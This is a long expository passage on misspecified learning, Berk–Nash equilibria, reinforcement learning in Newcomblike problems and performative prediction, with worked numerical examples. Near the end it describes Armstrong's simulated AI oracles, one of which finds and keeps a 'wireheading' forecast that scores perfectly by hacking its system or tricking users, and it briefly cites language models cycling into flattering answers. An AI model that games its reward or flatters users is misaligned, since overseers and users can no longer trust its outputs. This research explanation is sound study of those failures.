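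Esponda and Pouzo showed that if the hypothesis class contains the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. The truth has zero divergence, so every other best-fit hypothesis must also have zero divergence and match everything the learner observes. If all the best-fit hypotheses also agree about untried actions, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

For a misspecified learner, the analyst can calculate the smallest divergence at the equilibrium. If it is zero, the learner's beliefs match its observations, and it is wrong only about actions it does not take. This is true of the worker and of both rows in the seller's table. At the equilibrium effort of 0.618, for example, the worker predicts output correctly, but it would predict 1.85 for an effort of 1, which would produce 2. If the smallest divergence is positive, the learner's predictions remain wrong even for the data it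 observes. The monopolist expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high price, but sells 34 and 2. It keeps this belief because every other hypothesis in its class fits worse.

Even when the divergence is zero, a misspecified learner differs from the diner in what it can learn from experiments. A seller whose hypotheses allowed the rival to react could also get stuck at low output if it initially expected high output to do badly, but enough trials would correct it. The seller that neglects causation pools all its rounds into one estimate. If it tries high output in one round out of ten, the rival produces 2 units in 63 per cent of all rounds, so p is still well above 1/2 and low output still looks better. The seller earns an average of 2.33 in the trial rounds and 1.83 in the others, but it can only attribute the difference to luck. It would come to prefer high output only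 if it produced it in more than half of all rounds.

When the seller divides its rounds equally between the two outputs, the best fit is p = 1/2, and the seller expects to earn 2.00 from either output. This is a third Berk–Nash equilibrium, and here the model's error is visible in the seller's data, since the rival behaves differently in the two kinds of round. The equilibrium is fragile because any run of outcomes that moves p away from 1/2 gives the seller a reason to favour one output.

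Learners can also credit themselves with influence they do not have. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the instructor believes that the second will equal the first, apart from noise and the effect of the feedback. If the instructor criticises every performance below average, the criticised students score −0.80 on average the first time and 0 the next. The best-fit hypothesis is that criticism raises performance by 0.80 and, by the same reasoning, that praise lowers it by 0.80. In equilibrium the instructor criticises even some good performances, and refrains from criticising more only because being unfair would hurt their reputation. This belief does not fit the instructor's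 own records, because students improve far more after a terrible performance than after a slightly weak one, whereas every one of the instructor's hypotheses implies that criticism helps both equally.

A false model can also lead to the optimal action. Esponda and Pouzo compare two people who face a progressive income tax and wrongly believe that the tax rate on extra income is the same at every income. One thinks tax is a fixed share of income, learns the average rate, which is lower than the rate on extra income, and works too much. The other thinks tax is a fixed share of income plus or minus a fixed amount. Under the example's assumptions, this person learns the expected rate on extra income at their level of effort and works the optimal amount.

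### Missing arrows in a causal graph

Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, describes a learner's mistaken model as a causal graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that changing X may change Y. The graph cannot contain loops, so representing feedback between a forecast and an outcome requires separate points for each period. For example, an arrow can run from this year's shortage to next year's announced forecast. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) give an informal introduction in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*.

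A graph determines how the learner puts its data together. If the learner believes that X affects Y and that Y affects Z, with no other arrows, it calculates

P(X, Y, Z) = P(X) · P(Y|X) · P(Z|Y)

It takes each factor from long-run data, so each factor is accurate. But the product can be wrong if X also affects Z directly. The seller's graph has no arrow from its own output to the rival's, so the seller multiplies the overall frequency of each output by the overall frequency of each response. This gives the same pooled estimate of p as minimising the KL divergence.

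Ambuehl and colleagues mention a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits its campaign with sales that might have happened anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose the firm sells 200 units in December and 100 in every other month, whether or not it advertises. The month affects both advertising and sales, but the firm's graph contains only an arrow from advertising to sales. If the firm advertises only in December, it concludes that a campaign adds 100 sales. If it advertises in December and June, average sales in those months are 150, and it concludes that a campaign adds 50. The apparent effect of advertising depends on when the firm advertises. If a campaign costs as much as the profit on 50 sales, advertising in December and one other month appears to break even, so the firm has no reason to change, even though both campaigns waste money.

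Because behaviour can alter its own perceived consequences in this way, Spiegler defines optimal choice as a "personal equilibrium". Esponda and Pouzo read it as a single-learner version of Berk–Nash equilibrium that does not model the learning process. Graphs describe missing or misplaced causes concisely, but they are not meant for errors about quantities. The overconfident worker, for example, has the right graph but overestimates their own ability. Some wrong graphs also create no feedback between behaviour and belief. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) analyses people who mistake an effect for a cause in a setting where their own behaviour does not change what they infer, so ordinary optimisation is enough.

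The graph can also show whether a learner's forecasts will be wrong on average. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (2016), Spiegler proved that a graph rules out such errors if and only if it is "perfect", meaning that it directly links any two variables that it treats as causes of a third. The seller's graph is not perfect, because it treats the two firms' outputs as unlinked causes of profit. When the seller divides its rounds equally between its two output levels, it expects an average profit of 2.00 but earns 2.08. Its forecasts of the rival's output are exactly right on average, although they are wrong after each of the seller's own choices.

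### Environments with changing states

So far, the learner has faced the same problem in every round. Often, however, an action also changes the situation in which the learner makes its next choice. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, extend the definition to such cases. A state s describes the current situation, and Q(s′|s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the learner takes action a in state s. An equilibrium is now a set of long-run shares m(s, a), one for each combination of state and action. Optimality and best fit must hold as before, with the fit weighted by these shares. The shares must also reproduce themselves, so that for every state s′

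m(s′) = Σ Q(s′|s, a) · m(s, a)

where m(s′) is the total share of time spent in s′.

One of their examples is a learner who does not realise that success today makes success tomorrow easier, like a firm unaware of word-of-mouth advertising. Suppose a success is worth 1, and high effort costs 0.4 and always succeeds. Low effort costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.8 after a success but only 0.2 after a failure. The best policy is high effort after a failure and low effort after a success, which earns about 0.77 per period. But the learner believes that low effort succeeds with some constant probability θ, and prefers it whenever θ is above 0.6.

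If the learner always chose low effort, it would succeed half the time, conclude that θ = 0.5, and switch to high effort. If it almost always chose high effort, nearly every task would follow a success, so low effort would succeed about 80 per cent of the time when the learner tried it, and it would switch to low effort. In the equilibrium where effort does not depend on the previous result, the learner chooses low effort in five periods out of six. It succeeds in two thirds of all periods, so low effort succeeds 0.8 · 2/3 + 0.2 · 1/3 = 0.6 of the time, and the learner is indifferent between low and high effort. It earns 0.60 per period, no more than if it always chose high effort.

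Berk–Nash equilibria are hard to compute because a tiny change in belief can make the optimal policy jump. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, smooth out the jumps by adding a reward for randomness to the learner's objective. They then search for a hypothesis that best fits the data produced by the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis.

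Learning provides a weaker justification for equilibrium when states change. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the long-run shares converge, they converge to an equilibrium, provided that the best-fit hypotheses agree about the actions taken and one further condition holds. This further condition is met if the learner believes the current state has no effect on the next one, as in the effort example, if the data determine a unique belief about every action in every state, or if the learner keeps visiting every state and its intended behaviour converges.

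Without such a condition, even a learner whose hypotheses include the truth can settle on behaviour that is not an equilibrium. In Esponda and Pouzo's counterexample, the learner keeps choosing a safe action over a risky two-step plan because it knows that success in the first step would prove that the second must fail. But the definition of equilibrium holds beliefs fixed, which means treating the learner as if it would still be uncertain after the first step. Under that assumption the plan is better than the safe action, so the definition wrongly excludes the learner's settled behaviour.

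## Working out which stable belief the learner will reach

The seller that neglects causation has three equilibria: always low output, always high output, and an equal split between the two. An analyst cannot tell from this list which one to expect, and some learners never settle on any equilibrium. The seller's problem is simple enough to solve exactly.

### How early luck decides the seller's output

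Suppose the seller starts with equal weight on every value of p, the probability that its rival produces 2 units. It then prefers low output if the rival has produced 2 units in more than half of the rounds so far, and high output if the rival has done so in fewer than half. At exactly half, it tosses a coin.

The lead is the gap between the number of rounds in which the rival produced 2 units and the number in which it produced 1. The rival usually produces 2 units when the seller's output is low and 1 unit when it is high, so when one count is ahead, the lead grows by one with probability 2/3 and shrinks by one with probability 1/3.

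Let r be the probability that a lead of one ever falls to zero. It does so in the next round with probability 1/3. Otherwise the lead grows to two and must then fall by one twice, which happens with probability r². Therefore

r = 1/3 + (2/3) · r²

The solutions are r = 1 and r = 1/2. If r were 1, the lead would keep returning to zero, which is impossible because it grows by an average of one third per round. So r is 1/2. The seller loses a lead of k only if it falls by one k times, so the probability of ever losing it is 2^(−k).

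After a tie, the seller is equally likely to end up at either output. If it has observed high rival output k more times than low, it therefore ends up at low output with probability 1 − 2^(−(k+1)). After a tie, one observation of high rival output raises this probability from 1/2 to 3/4, and a lead of five raises it to 98 per cent. On average, the counts return to a tie only once. A seller that is unlucky in its first few rounds will probably earn 1.83 per round forever instead of 2.33.

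A prior that favors one stable belief makes the learner more likely to reach it but does not guarantee it. A seller that starts as though it had already seen ten extra rounds of high rival output still has a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up at high output.

### Which equilibria can last

Fudenberg and colleagues proved general results of this kind for learners with finitely many actions and outcomes. Let Θ(a) be the best-fit set for action a, and F(μ) the set of optimal actions under belief μ. An action a is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is in F(μ) for some belief μ confined to Θ(a). This does not guarantee a lasting outcome, because the learner's belief may keep moving among the hypotheses in Θ(a), as it did for the fair coin with two equally bad hypotheses.

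A uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium is an action a that can stay optimal through these movements. For every θ in Θ(a), a must be optimal under some belief that gives weight only to hypotheses that make the same prediction about a as θ does. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that a learner's action can settle only on a uniform equilibrium, however patient the learner is.

One of their examples is a shop that can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 for a product. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the shop believes that they are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. The lower range predicts 3/8 and the higher range predicts 5/8, so they fit equally well. The best price is 4 under the lower range and 5 under the higher one, which makes 5 an equilibrium but not a uniform one. Eventually, a run of customers who don't buy convinces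 the shop that the lower range is right, and it cuts the price to 4. Three quarters of customers then buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so the shop returns to 5. The price never settles, even though 5 is the only equilibrium.

An equilibrium with action a is uniformly strict if a is the only optimal action (F(μ) = {a}) under every belief μ confined to Θ(a). Fudenberg and colleagues proved that the actions in these equilibria are exactly the "uniformly stable" ones. An action a is uniformly stable if, for any κ between 0 and 1, there is an ε such that a learner will settle on a with probability above 1 − κ whenever it starts with more than 1 − ε of its weight on hypotheses whose predictions about a are within ε of a best fit. The seller's low and high outputs are both uniformly strict, but its equal split is not, because the seller is indifferent at p = 1/2.

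Uniformly strict equilibria are stable because once belief is close enough to Θ(a), the learner takes action a, and the resulting data tend to keep belief there. Conversely, suppose some hypothesis in Θ(a) makes another action at least as good as a. A learner that is certain of this hypothesis can take the other action forever, since no data will change its belief.

### Why pooling data keeps every strict equilibrium within reach

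Stability only describes learners that start close to an equilibrium. For learners with causation neglect, Fudenberg and colleagues proved the stronger result that a learner starting from any prior that gives some weight to every neighbourhood in the hypothesis class has a positive probability of ending at each uniformly strict equilibrium. The seller's 1 in 2,048 chance is an example.

The proof requires the learner to pool its data across actions, as the seller does, so that every round counts as evidence about both outputs. A seller producing low output can therefore switch to high output after an unusual run of low rival output, and the new data will then probably keep it there.

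Fudenberg and colleagues use their central bank to show what can happen without pooling. Pegging the currency makes booms more likely but exposes the bank to speculative attacks. The bank knows that attacks never happen under a floating rate, and it thinks the probability of an attack under a peg is either 10 per cent, the true figure, or 90 per cent. A boom is worth 1 under a floating rate and 1.5 under a peg, and an attack costs 1. Pegging earns 1.15 on average and floating only 0.5, and pegging is a uniformly strict equilibrium. But a bank that is almost sure of the 90 per cent figure expects at most about 0.6 from a peg. If it is equally optimistic about booms under both policies, it expects more from floating, so it floats. Floating produces data about booms but none about attacks under a peg, so no sequence of outcomes can correct the bank's belief about attacks.

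Patience can sometimes replace pooling. If a learner's beliefs about different actions are independent, and it cares enough about the future, it will try actions that might turn out better. Fudenberg and colleagues show that it then has a positive probability of reaching any strict equilibrium at which the best-fit hypotheses all predict the same outcomes for the action taken. But however patient the bank is, a sufficiently pessimistic prior will keep it from ever trying a peg.

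Partial pooling can be enough to create a trap. In another of their examples, a worker's task succeeds one time in twelve with no effort, half the time with moderate effort and nine times in ten with high effort. The worker underestimates how much effort matters and attributes the rest to an unknown level of skill. After many failures without effort, the worker concludes that their skill is very low and that even high effort would succeed only five times in twelve, too rarely to justify the effort. From any such prior, the worker may end up making either no effort or high effort.

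### Ties between explanations

Uniform equilibrium still does not determine what the learner believes when many hypotheses make the same predictions about its usual action. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) studies learners whose hypotheses form a continuum. In one example, a worker whose career has stalled is uncertain about ability q and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The worker's model predicts averages of q(c − d) and q(q − c) for two measures of success, where d is a known constant. The true averages are both zero, and two explanations fit them perfectly. Either the worker has no ability, whatever the circumstances, or ability and circumstances both equal d.

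After n observations, the hypotheses that remain plausible are those whose predictions are within roughly 1/√n of the truth. Those near the first explanation form a strip along q = 0, whose area shrinks like 1/√n. Those near the second form a patch whose area shrinks like 1/n, because both unknowns must be nearly exact. The odds in favour of having no ability therefore grow roughly like √n, even though the two explanations fit equally well. For any smooth prior that is positive everywhere, belief concentrates on explanations that depend on fewer exact conditions on the unknowns, or that still fit when those conditions are missed by a wider margin.

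This rules out some equilibria. Paying to change roles may make sense to a worker who believes the second explanation, and is then a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But the worker increasingly believes they have no ability, which makes paying seem pointless, so they cannot settle on changing roles. Jin also describes a worker who cycles between two jobs even though the true hypothesis is in the class. The worker learns the truth in one job and gradually returns to the simpler explanation in the other. With a correct model, such cycling can happen only for a set of true values that has prior probability zero.

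### The monopolist that never settles

Nyarko's monopolist, which charges either 2 or 10, has no equilibrium at a single price, so it keeps switching between the two, but the share of time it spends at each price converges.

Let σ be the share of periods in which it has charged 10. As long as σ is small, its best-fitting hypothesis has α = 40, the highest value in its class, and the slope

β(σ) = (3 + 92σ) / (1 + 24σ)

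which comes from minimising the squared errors in predicted sales at the two prices, weighted by 1 − σ and σ. The monopolist expects revenue of 2(α − 2β) at the low price and 10(α − 10β) at the high price. The high price looks better if α is greater than 12β, which for α = 40 means a slope below 10/3. Setting β(σ) equal to 10/3 gives σ = 1/36. Below that share the monopolist wants to charge 10, and above it, 2.

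To show that σ actually approaches 1/36, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), approximated the learning process by a smooth motion. After t periods, charging 10 once more raises σ by (1 − σ)/(t + 1), and charging 2 lowers it by σ/(t + 1). These steps shrink as t grows, so the path of σ looks smoother and smoother when time τ is measured by the logarithm of t. On that scale, the rate of change of σ is

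- 1 − σ when σ is below 1/36
- −σ when σ is above 1/36
- any value between −σ and 1 − σ when σ equals 1/36, because the monopolist is then indifferent.

For other learners, the shares move towards some mix of the actions that are optimal under a best-fit belief. Mathematicians call such a rule a differential inclusion, because it gives a set of possible rates of change where a differential equation gives only one. Esponda and Pouzo explain that over any fixed stretch of τ, the learner's actual path comes ever closer to some solution of the inclusion. If all solutions approach a single point at a common rate, the learner's shares converge to that point with probability one.

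For the monopolist, the share of periods in which it charges 10 reaches 1/36 in every solution. Suppose it has charged 10 in each of its first ten periods. Ignoring random noise, it will then charge 2 until those ten periods are 1/36 of the total, which takes another 350 periods. After that, it charges 10 just often enough to keep the share near 1/36. Its average revenue approaches 66.7 per period, slightly less than the 68 it would earn by always charging 2.

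The method cannot show that a learner will leave an unstable equilibrium. In the seller's case, the inclusion also allows the shares to stay at an equal split. The random walk rules this out, because the lead grows without limit and the seller eventually keeps to one output.

Li and Oikonomou (2024) proved in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* that the shares converge for a learner with two actions that maximises its immediate payoff, barring exact coincidences among the divergences of its hypotheses. They also constructed an example with three actions in which the shares never converge.

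Many practical systems experiment more than this monopolist does. With Thompson sampling, a learner draws one hypothesis at random in each period, with probabilities given by its current belief, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes such a learner when it has two hypotheses with different optimal actions. If each hypothesis fits better than the other on data from its own optimal action, belief converges to one of them, and which one depends on chance early in learning. If one hypothesis fits better on data from both actions, belief converges to it. If each fits worse than the other on data from its own optimal action, belief fluctuates forever, and an analyst can predict only how much time the learner will spend near each belief.

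Dai and colleagues applied this to a firm that is wrong about how strongly price affects demand. A firm that overestimates the effect always settles on one price, possibly the wrong one. A firm that underestimates it, as Nyarko's monopolist does, may switch between prices forever.

### A bound on everything that can persist

Solving a differential inclusion is difficult when there are many actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, offer a simpler calculation that gives a weaker result. For any set of actions A, let Γ(A) contain every action that is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mix of actions in A. An analyst starts with all the available actions and applies Γ repeatedly. The actions that remain at every step are called "rationalizable". With probability one, every action that the learner takes infinitely often is rationalizable, whether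 or not the learner's behaviour settles.

The overconfident worker shows how effective this can be. When the worker chooses effort a, the estimated return is (1 + a)/(2 + a), and the worker's new effort equals that estimate. Suppose that effort can take any value from 0 to 1. The best-fitting estimate then lies between 0.5 and 0.667, so the worker cannot keep choosing efforts outside that range. Efforts within it produce estimates between 0.6 and 0.625, and the next step narrows the range to between 0.615 and 0.619. Repeating the step shrinks the range to the equilibrium of 0.618, so the worker's effort must converge there. The analyst can show this without studying the path of learning.

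For the monopolist, however, the bound excludes neither price. Each price is optimal given the data the other generates, so both are rationalizable, and the calculation does not produce the share of 1/36. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes a similar two-action cycle for language models that give either flattering or honest answers. Both of the seller's outputs are also rationalizable, although the seller will eventually settle on one.

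### Small errors in the model

For the overconfident worker, a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct beliefs. If the worker's true ability is 1 and the worker believes it is 1.01, effort settles at about 0.995, close to the optimum of 1.

Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii showed that this can fail completely. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo recount, a person chooses how much effort to put into finding out whether their own ability is low or high. They prefer to make less effort, and effort is useful only while they are uncertain, so it falls towards zero as they become sure of either answer. Suppose, for illustration, that good news arrives with probability 0.31 + aθ, where a is effort and θ is 0.2 for low ability and 0.4 for high. The person's ability is low, and they wrongly believe that the first term is 0.30.

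As the person becomes confident of the truth, which is that their ability is low, effort drops, say to 0.05. Good news now arrives with probability 0.32. The person's model predicts 0.31 if ability is low and 0.32 if it is high, so the evidence favours high ability and pushes the person away from the truth. If the person instead becomes confident that their ability is high, effort also drops and the evidence still favours high ability. In the long run, the person becomes certain that their ability is high, which is wrong.

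The same thing happens with a smaller error. If the person believed that the first term was 0.3099, the evidence would still favour the false hypothesis once effort was low enough, and growing confidence always lowers effort that far. With more than two possible levels of ability, belief converges to the highest one, whatever the true level is. With two levels, complete certainty in either hypothesis reduces effort to zero, where both hypotheses fit equally well, so both certainties are Berk–Nash equilibria. To find out which one can last, we have to examine how nearby beliefs change.

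These examples differ in how informative the data remain near the truth. The overconfident worker's output keeps providing evidence about θ, which outweighs a small error. In Frick, Iijima and Ishii's example, useful evidence disappears as confidence grows, while the effect of the error stays the same size. The person may still spend a long time near the truth, because learning is slow when effort is low.

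Small errors can matter for other reasons too. Jin found that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which of several explanations a learner adopts. Li and Oikonomou showed that when an employee's beliefs are slightly wrong, even the best possible contract can earn the employer much less.

### Reinforcement learners whose policy affects their rewards

Many reinforcement learning systems keep a running estimate of the reward from each action rather than explicit hypotheses about the world. They increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. Such a system would avoid the seller's mistake if it tried both outputs often enough, because it keeps a separate average for each.

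A learner can still go wrong if rewards depend on its policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its actions). Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers would treat it the same either way, and careful driving might earn more reward. But once drivers learn that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them, which lengthens journeys and removes some of the safety benefit.

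Bell and colleagues proved that these systems can converge only to "ratifiable" policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest expected reward when the environment responds to that policy. The proof assumes that the system's estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and that it eventually almost always takes an action whose estimated reward is close to the highest. As with Berk–Nash equilibrium, the policy has to be optimal given the data it produces. If the system stops exploring, the actions it still takes must be equally good, but untried actions may be better. Any policy of always taking the same action meets this weaker condition, much as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

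A ratifiable policy can earn far less than the best policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take one closed box or that box plus a smaller visible prize, and a predictor fills the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the prize. In Bell and colleagues' version, if the agent's policy takes only the closed box with probability x, then taking that box alone earns 10x on average and taking the prize too earns 5 + 10x. Taking the prize too earns 5 more for any fixed x, so the only ratifiable policy is x = 0, which earns 5, whereas x = 1 would earn 10.

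If rewards change continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but the system may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo and dies if Death is in the same city. Death predicts the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A system that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, apart from rare random experiments, never gives the two cities equal probability, so it cannot converge.

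Systems whose choice probabilities change gradually with their estimates can do better. A softmax rule gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimates. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the puzzle in which meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, so that the ratifiable policy is to go there two thirds of the time. The system reliably found this policy if its randomness declined slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action equally often. Learning pushes a softmax system away from this policy when it gets close, and they proved that the system almost surely never converges.

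Even the long-run shares of the actions may fail to converge. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the system's probability of playing each move, with a loss ten times as bad as a win is good. The move the system played most often kept changing, and each cycle lasted longer than the one before. They conjecture that the shares never converge but have not proved it.

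One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In Newcomb's problem, this would show that always taking one box earns more. Bell and colleagues consider this promising in principle but do not know how practical it would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes a related approach. Its agent, designed for simple Newcomb-like problems, plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward across a set of possible environments.

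## Applying the analysis to a forecaster

A published forecast is an action, like the seller's output or the monopolist's price. The forecaster announces a number x, people react, and the outcome y is f(x) on average, where f is the reaction function. The forecaster cares only about accuracy and can announce any number in a range, so its stable beliefs are easier to find than the seller's.

### Why stable forecasts are fixed points

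Suppose the forecaster tries to minimise its squared error, (x − y)², and has causation neglect. Under each of its hypotheses, y follows a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, whatever the forecast x. Both θ and x can take any value in the same interval. People react only to the latest forecast, and always in the same way.

As *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) restates for a single learner, Berk–Nash equilibrium requires an optimal action and a best-fit belief. A forecaster that is certain of θ expects a squared error of (x − θ)² + 1, so it announces x = θ. While forecast x is public, the KL divergence of hypothesis θ is

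K(θ, x) = ½ · (f(x) − θ)² + c(x)

where c(x) does not depend on θ. The best fit is therefore θ = f(x). Both conditions hold exactly when x = f(x), so the stable beliefs inside the interval are the fixed points of f. The same is true of yes-or-no events when each hypothesis is a constant probability, which is why the food agency's only stable belief is 0.5.

The ends of the interval are an exception. If the lowest permitted forecast leads to even lower outcomes, the lowest value of θ fits best, and the forecaster stays there even though its forecasts are always too high.

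Performative stability leads to the same forecasts. A predictor is performatively stable if it is optimal for the data its own deployment produces. While x is public, an alternative forecast x′ has an average squared error of (x′ − f(x))² plus the variance of the outcome. This error is smallest when x′ = f(x), so x is stable exactly when x = f(x). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that a probability forecast is likewise a fixed point if and only if it is performatively stable.

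The two concepts can give different forecasts under other measures of error. Suppose the outcome is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise, regardless of the forecast. A model trained to minimise absolute error would predict the median, 0. A Bayesian forecaster with the normal hypotheses above would learn the average, 1, and would announce 1 even under absolute error, because it believes the median and the average are equal.

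Squared error also gives the forecaster only one best forecast for each belief, so it cannot mix two forecasts as the monopolist mixed two prices. The agency therefore has no stable belief in the earlier example, where shortages follow all forecasts below 0.5 and no others. But it can mix two forecasts if it may announce only whole percentages. If it announces 49 per cent in 49.5 per cent of years and 50 per cent in the rest, shortages occur in 49.5 per cent of years. Both announcements are equally close to that rate, so the agency has no reason to change.

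### Which fixed points attract the forecaster

A forecaster settles at a fixed point only if forecasts that start near it move closer. Whether they do depends on s, the slope of f at the fixed point, and on how the forecaster treats old data.

Under full retraining, the forecaster uses only the newest data. If each forecast stays in force long enough to reveal its average outcome, the forecast after x is f(x). If a forecast is a small distance e from the fixed point, the next one is about s · e from it. The distance shrinks if s is between −1 and 1, and grows if s is outside that range.

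A Bayesian forecaster with the normal hypotheses and a nearly flat prior keeps all its data and announces the average of past outcomes. The forecast after t outcomes is

x(t+1) = x(t) + (y(t) − x(t)) / t

On average, y(t) − x(t) equals f(x) − x, which is about −(1 − s) · e near the fixed point. The forecast therefore moves towards the fixed point whenever s is below 1, however steeply f slopes downwards. Early steps may overshoot, but later ones are too small to do so. The smooth approximation in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, which gave the monopolist's long-run shares, implies here that the distance to the fixed point shrinks like t^(−(1−s)), apart from random noise.

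| Slope of f at the fixed point | Full retraining on the newest data | Averaging all past data |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Overshoots by more each time | Attracts |
| Between −1 and 1 | Attracts | Attracts |
| Above 1 | Repels | Repels |

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves both conditions for reactions that are linear in the forecast. Full retraining converges from any starting point if and only if the slope of the reaction is between −1 and 1. Small corrections whose size falls like 1/t, which amount to averaging when predicting a single number, need only a slope below 1 to converge.

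Some forecasters fall between these cases and move a fixed share w of the way from the last forecast to the newest average outcome. Each round then multiplies the distance to a fixed point with slope s by 1 − w(1 − s). A forecaster that moves halfway (w = 1/2) is attracted to fixed points with slopes between −3 and 1.

For the food agency, s is 0.8, so both methods lead to 0.5, but averaging is much slower. If the agency starts at 0.1 and fully retrains each round, it reaches 0.457 after ten rounds. If it averages all its data and counts the initial 0.1 as one year's evidence, it reaches only about 0.33 after a hundred years. Hardt finds the same kind of slowdown for language models that train on a growing pool of human-written and model-generated text.

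When a forecast is self-defeating, full retraining can diverge while averaging converges. Suppose a navigation app announces a travel time of x minutes for a short cut. Longer announced times keep drivers away, so the true time is 75 − 1.5x. The fixed point is 30 minutes and the slope is −1.5. If the app starts at 28 minutes and fully retrains on only the latest travel time, it announces 33, 25.5, 36.75 and then about 19.9, with growing swings. If it averages all past travel times instead, it announces 33, 29.25, 29.88 and 29.95, approaching the fixed point.

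Self-fulfilling forecasts can have several fixed points. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Answers of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all come true, but 0.8 is unstable. For illustration, let f(x), the chance of success when the forecast is x, be 0.1 up to x = 0.45, then 2x − 0.8 up to x = 0.85, and 0.9 above that. The slope is 2 at 0.8 and zero at the other two fixed points. If a forecaster rates many such startups and fully retrains each time, its forecast moves from 0.75 to 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.1. From 0.82, it moves to 0.84, 0.88 and then 0.9. With averaging, chance results early on can also move the forecast across 0.8 in either direction.

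### Armstrong's simulation

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, simulated forecasters of this kind as simple models of an oracle, an AI system meant only to answer questions. Forecasts ranged from −5 to 5, and the reaction function was

- f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1
- f(x) = x + 1 for x between −1 and 1
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for x above 1.

Outcomes varied around f(x) with a standard deviation of 0 for forecasts below −2.5, 1 for forecasts between −2.5 and 1, and x for higher forecasts. Armstrong made an exception for a tiny region around 2.5, where the forecast was perfectly accurate. This region represented "wireheading", in which an oracle gets a perfect score by hacking the system or tricking its users.

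The function has fixed points at −2 and 4. At a fixed point the average loss equals the variance of the outcome, so it is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. The lowest loss without cheating is 0.25, at −2.5, which is not quite a fixed point.

Armstrong's "deluded" oracle had causation neglect. It began with a random forecast and then, for 10,000 steps, announced the average of all the outcomes it had seen. In 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs it settled at 4, with a loss of 16. In the other 30.7 per cent it became stuck at −5, with a loss of 9. It never settled at −2, and its average loss was lower early in learning than after it converged.

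The slopes explain these results. At the fixed point 4, the slope is 19/6 − 4, or about −0.83, so nearby forecasts converge to it. At −2 the slope is 2, so nearby forecasts move away. Forecasts below −2 lead to even lower outcomes, so the oracle's forecasts fall until they reach their lower limit of −5, where the average outcome is −8. About 70 per cent of possible starting forecasts lie above −2, which is close to the share of runs that ended at 4, although random noise carried some runs across −2.

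This oracle averages, so 4 would still attract it if the parabola were steeper, even at a slope of −3 or −30, although larger early swings might send more runs to −5. Armstrong remarks in a footnote that with a steeper parabola, 4 would no longer attract and the oracle would behave chaotically. That is a risk under full retraining once the slope falls below −1.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) supports this with an extreme case, in which the reaction drops from 1 to 0 as the forecast passes one half. Under full retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while forecasts based on all past data approach one half.

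Armstrong's other three designs did not have this blind spot:

- A "low bandwidth" oracle could announce only the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spent 1,000 steps trying them in turn and then kept to the one with the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3 per cent of runs and −3 in 49.7 per cent. Both have a true loss of 1, so chance decided between them.
- A "high bandwidth" oracle did the same with 101 values, spaced a tenth apart. It found −2.5, but it also found the cheating forecast of 2.5, and announced that for the rest of the run. A later section takes up the risks of forecasters that can discover their own influence.
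- A "counterfactual" oracle had its forecast erased one time in ten, so that the world reacted as if it had announced 0. It learned only from those steps, when its forecast could not affect the outcome, and its estimate quickly approached the correct value of 1. On other steps this was not a forecast of what would happen, since announcing 1 leads to an average outcome of 2.

### From a single forecast to a predictive model

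Most machine learning systems make a separate prediction for each person or item. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to such systems in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field. One of their examples is a bank that charges applicants more interest if its model rates them as risky, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. Applicants may also change their finances to get a better rating, so the model can affect its inputs as well as the outcomes.

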